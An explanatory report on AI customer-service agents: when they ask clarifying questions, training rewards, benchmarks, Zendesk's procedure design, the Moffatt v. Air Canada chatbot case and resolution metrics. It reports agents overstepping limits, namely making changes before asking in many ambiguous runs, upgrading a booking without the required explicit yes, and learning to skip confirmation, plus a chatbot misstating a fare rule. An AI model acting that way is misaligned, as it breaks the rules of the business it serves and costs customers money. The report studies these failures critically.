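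Deng and colleagues also trained clarifiers on other rewards and paired them with the Qwen3-8B agent. In one version, the reward came from a language model that ranked the candidate questions by quality and relevance. The resulting clarifier asked 2.9 questions per task, and the agent passed 13.2% of tasks, fewer than with no clarifier. The language model had the same problem as ordinary raters, because it ranked the questions without information about what the answers would change.

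Another version rewarded the final probability of the goal without subtracting the earlier one, and success fell to 12.8%. The drop is hard to explain because all the candidates at one point in a conversation share the same earlier probability, so subtracting it should not change which ones score above average. The version without the subtraction may have scored silence differently, or differences of a few points on 165 tasks may be partly noise.

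### Rewarding the finished job

Another way to train the agent is to let it hold whole conversations with simulated customers and reward it only for the outcome. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this at the Chinese delivery company Meituan in *MUA-RL*. Their models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, first learned basic tool use from about 2,000 sample conversations. They then practised on the 165 retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench, attempting each task eight times per round, with GPT-4o playing the customer. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it completed the task within the rules and 0 otherwise.

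Under this scheme, the model gets no reward for asking a question, and it learns to ask one more often only if attempts that include it succeed more often than the others. It therefore can't be rewarded just for asking a vague question, as Deng and colleagues' first clarifier was. But the model gets one reward for a conversation that may contain twenty messages, so it has little indication of which message helped.

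τ-bench fails an agent that doesn't tell the customer certain facts, but Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement from their reward because it made it harder for their models to learn to use the tools. Under their reward, an agent could pass Mei Davis's task without telling her how much the exchanges would save.

Their largest model scored 67.3% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, 45.4% on airline and 28.3% on telecom. The retail and airline scores are inflated because those tasks are corrected versions of ones the model had trained on. The telecom score is a better guide to how well the training carries over, and it is below GPT-4.1's 34%.

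An agent has little reason to learn to ask questions if its simulated customers volunteer everything. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents with users who describe their needs less completely, as people with little technical experience often do. After training, the agents sometimes acted without confirmation. A model that learns mainly from successful outcomes can learn to skip confirmation because the task usually succeeds without it, but a real customer would bear the consequences when it doesn't.

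Success also has a price, which a score of 1 or 0 leaves out. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, also at Meituan, use the term "false successes" for cases that an agent resolves through needless compensation or a very long conversation. They built simulated customers from anonymised service logs and varied how freely the customers disclose facts, how they handle conflict and how steady their mood is. Their training signal for each turn adds up three parts before rescaling:

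signal = customer's final satisfaction + score for following service standards − λ × (1 if the turn used a costly action, otherwise 0)

The software adjusts the penalty λ during training. If a company wants to pay compensation in at most 10% of conversations and the agent is paying it in 15%, the software keeps raising λ until the rate comes down to 10%. A higher λ makes a voucher a less attractive way to please the customer. When the rate falls below 10%, the software lowers λ again. Gao and colleagues report that their agent resolved food-delivery cases better and at lower cost than commercial models and agents trained with other methods.

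A company could count questions against a budget in the same way, which would help determine how much information justifies asking a question. Information gain alone does not determine this. One weakness of the method is that the language model playing the customer also produces the satisfaction score, and people have been harder to satisfy than simulated customers.

### How often agents ask, and when

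An agent can ask when it should not, fail to ask when it should, or ask about the wrong thing. The most detailed counts of these errors come from other kinds of work, so they are a guide to the pattern of errors in customer service but not their rates.

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 command-line and office tasks, such as setting folder permissions and preparing a sales report. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either missing or ambiguous. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop and supplies its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

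| What the instruction lacked | Agent asked | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |

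Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counts as unfinished. The low scores for missing goals therefore partly reflect sensible behaviour. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by giving each run that asked a question the same agent's average result with complete instructions. Under this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals are missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing, because so few agents asked.

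The test behind the zero is harsher than it looks. In the sample task printed in the paper, the version with missing constraints drops the ban on protected files and also invites the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. But the 4.9% is a serious warning for customer service, because a missing goal is obvious, while an instruction with a missing limit, such as "Move my flight to Friday", looks complete.

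The harness, the software surrounding the model, mattered more than the model itself. One DeepSeek model asked questions in 47.3% of its incomplete runs in one harness and in 3.0% in another. A company that measures how often its agent asks questions should therefore measure again when it changes the harness, even if the model stays the same.

*LHAW* lets agents ask a simulated user questions during workplace, coding and tool-use tasks, most of which are missing something important. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and being able to ask raised both models' success by 32 points. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.73 questions per conversation and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.11, so GPT-5.2 bothered the user more for the same benefit. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A language model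 reviewed the trials with questions and judged that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of its trials and failed to ask needed ones in 21%, compared with 8% and 31% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A sentence in the prompt can change how often an agent asks questions. When the prompt described a user who was waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 tool-use trials. When it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, the model asked 124. The gain in its partial score fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. The model asked less than half as many questions but kept about two-thirds of the gain, so it mostly dropped the less useful ones.

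*Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, found that agents were less able to tell when a question was needed. Agents instructed to ask questions also did so on fully specified tasks, while agents discouraged from asking left out questions they needed to ask. In one set of fully specified tasks, 88% of the questions from Claude Haiku 4.5 were about style. A support agent with the same habit would ask a customer whether to send the receipt as a PDF without finding out the reason for the trip.

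*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests one cause of such errors. An agent that reports a single confidence score may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and only the second is a reason to ask. The method has the model report two numbers before each step, one for how likely its action is to help and one for how much the request leaves open. The agent asks if the second reaches 0.5. Half of the tasks, in a simulated shop and a simulated household, lacked a detail:

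| Model | Shop: incomplete tasks where it asked | Shop: share of its questions on incomplete tasks | Household: incomplete tasks where it asked | Household: share of its questions on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |

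An agent asking at random would put about half of its questions on incomplete tasks. In the shop, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than that, and Qwen3.5-35B did no better. Even so, the two numbers beat a single confidence score for most of the models. Producing them also took up reasoning that the models needed for the task. On a set of realistic website tasks with no deliberate gaps, GPT-5.1's success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, although the average loss over all models and tasks was under two points. The paper recommends training the distinction into the model, as Deng and colleagues' clarifier does for one narrow role. *CLEAT* (2026) goes further by training a small controller together with the agent, and its tests include τ²-bench.

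### When a lookup or a trial step is better

Some developers will object that an agent can often find out what it needs without asking the customer. It can look up the booking, or take a reversible step and see whether the customer complains. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of people, provides some support for this objection. When the testers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, its average task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference within the margin of error, and the number of steps rose from 28.1 to 37.6.

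Deng and colleagues count one case in their clarifier's favour even though its question added nothing. An airline customer says that travel insurance is "already added but not showing". The clarifier asks whether the reservation has insurance, then the agent checks the reservation and finds none. The customer had already said what they believed, and only the record could settle the matter.

However, forced questions may be poorly chosen, and the evidence is different when important information is missing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn requests into database queries. The agents tended to stop asking before they had resolved every ambiguity. Making them continue recovered a substantial part of their lost performance, though some of the extra questions were about things that did not matter. In AM-Bench, searching did not replace asking. When the context was ambiguous,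 agents used 181,000 tokens per run, up from 107,000, but their success rate fell from 76.5% to 27.8%.

The trial step is safe only if the agent knows it can undo it. Freezing a lost card meets this condition, but changing the flight date does not. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which checks tool-using agents for unauthorised changes, agents changed something before asking any questions in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. The rate of needless questions ranged from 2.6% to 17.3%, depending on the model. The two figures come from different tasks, but acting too soon was the more common error, and it usually does more harm.

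An agent should also look things up before it decides whether to ask a question. The airline's agent can't learn why the customer wants Friday from the fare rules, so reading them has zero information gain about the goal. But the agent does learn that £150 is at stake under one of the possible goals, which makes a question worth asking.

Deng and colleagues' clarifier follows that order because it runs after each tool call and is instructed not to ask questions that a tool could answer. It can ask between a lookup and the first write action, but it can't stop the agent from making a change first. In another of their cases, a customer wants a cabin upgrade for "up to $600" and doesn't say whether that limit covers the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent looks up the reservation and upgrades it before the clarifier asks what the customer meant. The price was within the limit, but the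 agent had broken the airline's rule against making changes without an explicit yes.

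## Two deployed systems: Air Canada's chatbot and Zendesk's procedure-following agents

An agent's bad advice costs nobody money in a simulation, but it cost Jake Moffatt money when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed them about a fare. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a public record of what the chatbot told Moffatt and what the error cost.

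### A bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who needed to travel immediately or had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's site with a different rule, under which customers could not claim the rate after completing their trip.

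Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount was, and an employee put the fare at about $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt bought a $794.98 ticket for the next day and, on 16 November, an $845.38 ticket home for the 18th. They applied for the reduced rate on the 17th. The airline refused, though in February an employee pointed out the link and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

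Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. There was no indication on the site that customers should trust one part of it more than another.

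Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and would have paid $979.48 at the reduced rate, including taxes. Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

### Would one correct answer have been enough?

On the simplest reading, the bot got one rule wrong, and the case has little to do with planning. Moffatt phoned about the discount on the first day and applied within a week, so they would probably have applied before travelling if the bot had told them to. The decision does not describe how the bot worked, and the reply may have been a fixed text that someone at the airline wrote. If so, correcting the text would have fixed the error, and a stronger model would not have helped.

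On the other reading, Moffatt asked about a fare rule, but the goal was to get to Toronto at an acceptable price. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare, so the purchase depended on whether Moffatt qualified for the reduced one. The bot's reply amounted to a plan with the steps in the wrong order: buy the ticket, fly, then find out about the discount. An agent serving the goal would have checked that a grandmother counted as immediate family, found out what proof the airline needed, and applied for the reduced fare before Moffatt paid.

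The phone call supports this second reading. The employee answered the question about price, and there is no evidence that the call covered when to apply. The $380 figure may have been correct, and it would have made the purchase look safer. The evidence is thin because the decision mentions the call only briefly, but it shows how a correct answer can leave a customer with the wrong plan.

The return flight also suggests that order mattered, because Moffatt had not yet flown home when they applied on 17 November. The decision does not address whether the return ticket could still have qualified under the rule on the linked page. An employee or agent who compared the application with the booking that day could at least have asked whether it did.

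The first reading explains the ruling and the simplest fix, because one accurate sentence would probably have saved Moffatt $650. But that sentence would only have helped customers who asked about bereavement fares. Someone who wrote "I need the next flight to Toronto, my grandmother has died" might have received an accurate list of flights and paid full price. The bot never changed anything in Air Canada's systems. The customer took the step that could not be undone, so even an agent that only answers questions needs to consider what the customer will do next.

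### How Zendesk turns business rules into steps

Zendesk sells customer service software to other companies. Its newer AI agents follow steps that each company lays down in advance, which is one way to prevent a mistake like Air Canada's. As OpenAI (2025), which supplies models for them, describes the design, four specialised agents divide the work:

1. A task identification agent works out what the customer needs. It can ask clarifying questions and distinguish similar problems.
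2. A retrieval agent answers questions from the company's documents. If a customer asks about payment options, it can first ask where they live.
3. A procedure compilation agent converts business rules written in ordinary language into a structured flow.
4. A procedure execution agent carries out the flow by calling the company's systems.

The compilation happens before any customer writes in. According to Zendesk, an employee opens a "use case", such as order status, and describes in plain text how to handle it, much as they would for a new colleague. The software then generates a map of the steps. The employee can't edit the map directly but can ask for changes in words, and publishes it once it looks right. Each block on the map has one job, such as asking a question, saving a detail, checking a condition, calling an outside system or passing the conversation to a person.

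The agent has some freedom within the procedure. Zendesk says it can skip a question the customer has already answered. If it asks for a tracking number and the customer replies, "Where do I find that?", it can explain and then return to the procedure. When no available step resolves the problem, the procedure can end early, and the agent tells the customer so.

The saved details do the same job as the slots in the travel program GUS, and the language model makes the conversation far less stiff. But like GUS, the agent depends on someone having foreseen what the customer might want. In Zendesk's sample procedure for a damaged item, the agent apologises, collects the order number, a description and perhaps a photo, and creates a ticket. It then tells the customer that a support team will be in touch in three to five business days. No step asks whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement,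 or when they need it, so a customer whose broken vase was a present for Saturday gets the same reply as everyone else.

A bereavement procedure that had customers apply for the discount before buying a ticket would have handled Moffatt's question correctly every time. But Zendesk ties each procedure to one use case, so someone who asked only for the next flight would probably trigger the booking procedure, which would mention the discount only if its writer had thought to include a question about the reason for the trip. Similarly, if a customer said "I need to move my flight to Friday", the agent would ask whether they still wanted to travel only if someone had thought to add a block for that question.

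### Fixed procedures and free planning

A company can read a fixed procedure before customers see it, test each branch and know where the write actions are. If something goes wrong, an employee can find the faulty step and correct it for all customers. But the procedure covers only the goals its writer listed.

A model that plans freely from the business rules and its tools can find a solution nobody wrote down, as Claude Opus 4.5 did for the basic economy customer, but the company may or may not want such solutions. Free planning is also less consistent between conversations and can be slow.

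*Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark of how well support agents follow company procedures, compares two designs that fall in between. In one, the model receives the whole procedure in a single prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements. In the other, control software gives the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and chooses the next step based on the result of each tool call. The second design keeps irrelevant instructions out of the prompt, but it also hides later steps. The model can't notice that an early action will block a later one, so the software has to get the order right. The benchmark left out methods in which the model plans explicitly because they were too slow for live support.

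Other organisations share Zendesk's preference for control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) drew on interviews with 20 teams and survey responses on 86 systems in pilot or regular use. It found that 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person steps in, and concluded that organisations deliberately trade capability for controllability. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and only 40% of the systems served outside customers. Better models may also have shifted the balance towards free planning since the 2025 survey.

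In practice companies mix the two. Kharrat, who manages the product at Salesforce, divides control of its Agentforce agents into six levels. *How Zendesk uses agentic AI to deliver instant, human-like support at scale* (Lacey, 2025) describes the mix at Zendesk's own support desk. The agents write troubleshooting answers freely from the help pages but follow explicit rules for high-stakes actions, such as turning on data exports, which requires the right permissions, or international calling, which depends on signs of fraud. Lacey counts more than 60,000 automated requests a quarter, about 2,000 of them "workflow-heavy". If those figures are right, only about one automated request in thirty needed a long procedure.

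This division sorts requests by whether the agent changes anything. Air Canada's bot only answered a question, so it would have been free to respond without fixed wording or a fixed procedure. A company should also consider what a customer might buy, cancel or pay because of an answer, and set the wording or procedure in advance where a mistake would be expensive.

### What counts as a resolution

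Vendors report high success rates. In its account of Zendesk's pilot, OpenAI writes of raising automation "toward 80%". Storck (2025), a marketing manager at Zendesk, claims in *Enter your resolution era with Zendesk’s agentic AI* that the company's products resolve up to 80–90% of conversations. The rates Storck gives for individual customers are lower, at 59% for a Norwegian mobile provider and 66% for a chain of beauty salons. Forrester assumes 30% for a composite of several customers in its *Total Economic Impact* study of Zendesk, a type of study that vendors commission.

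These rates also depend on a definition, which Zendesk (2026) changed on 18 May 2026. It sorts conversations into four groups. In a verified resolution, further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. In a contained resolution, the agent handled a meaningful request and no person got involved. The other two groups are conversations that a person finished after the agent had contributed, and conversations that contained only small talk or system replies. The old rate was

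verified / all conversations × 100

and the new one is

(verified + contained) / all conversations × 100

Suppose a company has 100 conversations, of which 35 are verified as resolved, 25 are contained, 30 are finished by a person and 10 are only small talk. When its dashboard starts counting contained conversations as well as verified ones, its resolution rate rises from 35% to 60% with no change in the service. Zendesk announced this effect and still bills only for verified resolutions. Since a contained conversation may be one where the customer gave up, the company's bill is a better guide than its dashboard to how many problems were resolved.

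Even a verified resolution is weak evidence that the customer reached their goal. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a conversation counts only after 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation that finds the agent's response relevant. Elsewhere, Zendesk describes a stricter evaluation of whether the conversation solved the problem. Moffatt's chat might have passed either version, because the reply was relevant and appeared to settle the question, and Moffatt did not apply for the refund until six days later. A reviewer who saw only the conversation would have seen no sign that the rule the chatbot gave was false.

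### A field experiment at Alibaba

Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports the experiment, and Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes it for general readers. In August 2024, 302 randomly chosen support workers supervised an AI agent on chats that a model had classed as suitable for it, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of the study's 680,676 chats were classed as suitable.

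On those chats, the workers with the AI agent finished 16.8% faster. Customers were about as likely to contact the site again about the same problem within seven days, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) then compares the 11,069 chats that the agent began with similar chats that people handled from the start:

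| How the chat went | Share | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

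The agent finished about a third of the chats it began, all of which the company had judged suitable. These finished chats were about 2% of all chats at the desk, far below 80%. The share has surely risen since, because the agents of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but the ratings may not have improved as much. When the agent finished a chat alone, customers came back no more often than after talking to a person, but they liked the service much less, which the study attributes to the agent's style of communication.

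The seven-day measure also has limits. Across the whole study, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact, so even human workers often left something unresolved. A seven-day window would still have included Moffatt's return on the sixth day, which a 72-hour window would have missed.

卡優新聞網's *AI客服滿意度僅42% 逾3成轉真人通話碰壁* (2026) reports a survey by Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry in which 42% of users were satisfied with AI customer service and 23% were dissatisfied. Many of these users had used older systems with preset replies, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents. The survey is more informative about what users want, with 67% valuing correct and useful answers and only 32% valuing speed.

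### Thinking time and waiting time

Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a survey of 1,001 American adults in which more than half would give an automated system only three minutes. Parloa, which sells AI support agents, paid for the survey. At least half of GPT-5.2's replies on the τ-Banking tasks each took three minutes or more. At Taobao, where human agents handled nearly all the chats, the average delay before a reply was 15 seconds.

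Most deployed agents don't face this limit. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of the systems they surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond, though those were mostly doing background work. Only five of the 20 teams they interviewed needed real-time responses. A company can also let a model reason at length before answering an email, but in a live chat it has to choose which replies to spend that time on.

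A common approach is to send easy work to a small, fast model and hard work to a stronger one. In the survey, 59% of deployed systems used more than one model, sometimes for this reason. OpenAI says Zendesk tests models for each job on speed, cost and quality.

Hard messages are difficult to recognise from their wording. A router that relied on wording would send "I need to move my flight to Friday" to the small model because the message is short and clear. The fare rules would be a better guide. The small model could fetch the booking and the rules, and the software could bring in the stronger, slower model whenever the requested change would forfeit a refund or could not be reversed. Customers with simple requests, such as a receipt, would not have to wait for the slower model. Lacey reports that Zendesk's own desk loads more than 150 facts about the customer at the start of each conversation,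 so a router could often have the necessary facts before the first reply.

Asking the customer to confirm takes another message, but it is well worth doing before a write action. If Zendesk's agents already have the details that an action requires, they go ahead without asking again, so a company that wants an explicit yes has to write that question into the procedure. Zendesk also advises procedure writers to have the agent ask something before it checks a condition. Otherwise it may check before the customer has had a chance to reply, and send the same message twice.

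A confirmation question can also reveal the customer's goal if it mentions the refund. The agent could ask, "This costs £30, and you would lose the £150 you could get back by cancelling. Shall I go ahead?" The reluctant traveller, who didn't know a refund was available, would then probably stop the change. "Shall I move it to Friday?" would not bring this out. The agent has to ask for confirmation anyway, so the better question adds no extra message. A fixed procedure can do the same if its writer includes the refund in the question.

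### Handover as a step in the plan

Handing a conversation to an employee has a cost and a benefit, as asking a question does. For the customer who would lose £180 from a mistaken ticket change, a £2 question was worth asking if the chance of a mistake was above about 1%. Suppose a handover costs £9 in staff time and waiting, and the employee always finds the right answer. If the customer's reply still leaves doubt, the agent should hand over when the remaining chance of a £180 mistake exceeds 9/180, or 5%. Below that, it should change the ticket.

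*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a working system with this kind of threshold. A second model, trained on feedback from human operators, estimates confidence in each proposed action. The software carries out the action only if confidence is above a set level. Otherwise, it leaves that step to the operator and then continues from where the operator stopped. In a trial with about 15,000 customers per group, the system cut operators' active time by 39% without lowering the quality of support. A handover therefore doesn't have to end the agent's part in the conversation, whereas it does in τ²-bench and in Zendesk's procedures.

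The benefit of a handover also shrinks as the customer loses patience. At Taobao, workers who took over from the agent after software had detected frustration replied more slowly and wrote fewer messages than in other handovers. The study suggests that they thought the chat was past saving. Chats went better when a supervisor stepped in earlier, but supervisors chose which chats to enter, and frustrated customers may have had harder problems, so timing may explain only part of the difference. Even so, waiting for angry words is probably too late. An agent could hand over after a second failed attempt, or as soon as it finds that the rules forbid what the customer wants and it has no alternative to offer. Zendesk's sample procedures hand over after two failures, but those failures are badly formatted order numbers and email addresses.

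Zendesk's pricing, however, may discourage handovers to a person. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This protects the company using the agent from paying for failures, but Zendesk also earns nothing from a timely handover, so the company should set the handover conditions itself.

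An employee who takes over needs the agent's notes, or the customer has to start again. For the airline, these would include the request, the goal as far as the agent knows it, what the agent has looked up, and any changes it has made. The Taiwanese institute also advises keeping the conversation's context. In its survey, 57% of users had successfully transferred to a person, but 36% had experienced a failed transfer. A plan that ends with a transfer is incomplete if no employee is available. Overnight, the agent might freeze a lost card, or show the customer other flights without changing the ticket, then book a call for the morning.

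California has made part of this a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom's office approved Assembly Bill 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally, and protects customers whose account address is in California. During at least its regular business hours, such a business must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent. It must then make a "good faith effort" to do one of two things:

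- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes, or
- give them a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will contact them.

The business must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and all the waits together under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not cover email, web forms or voicemail, and the law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, among others. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), would have required human support within five minutes.

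An airline's agent could therefore satisfy the law by booking a call for the next business day. That would be useless to a customer whose flight leaves tonight, so the agent has to check the departure time before choosing between the two. The duty also begins only when the customer asks for a person. *Yapay zekâ müşteri hizmetlerinde sınıfta kaldı* (Oral, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 87% of customers wanted a human representative, so many will ask. But Moffatt had no reason to ask for one, at least about the 90 days, because the bot's answer looked complete.
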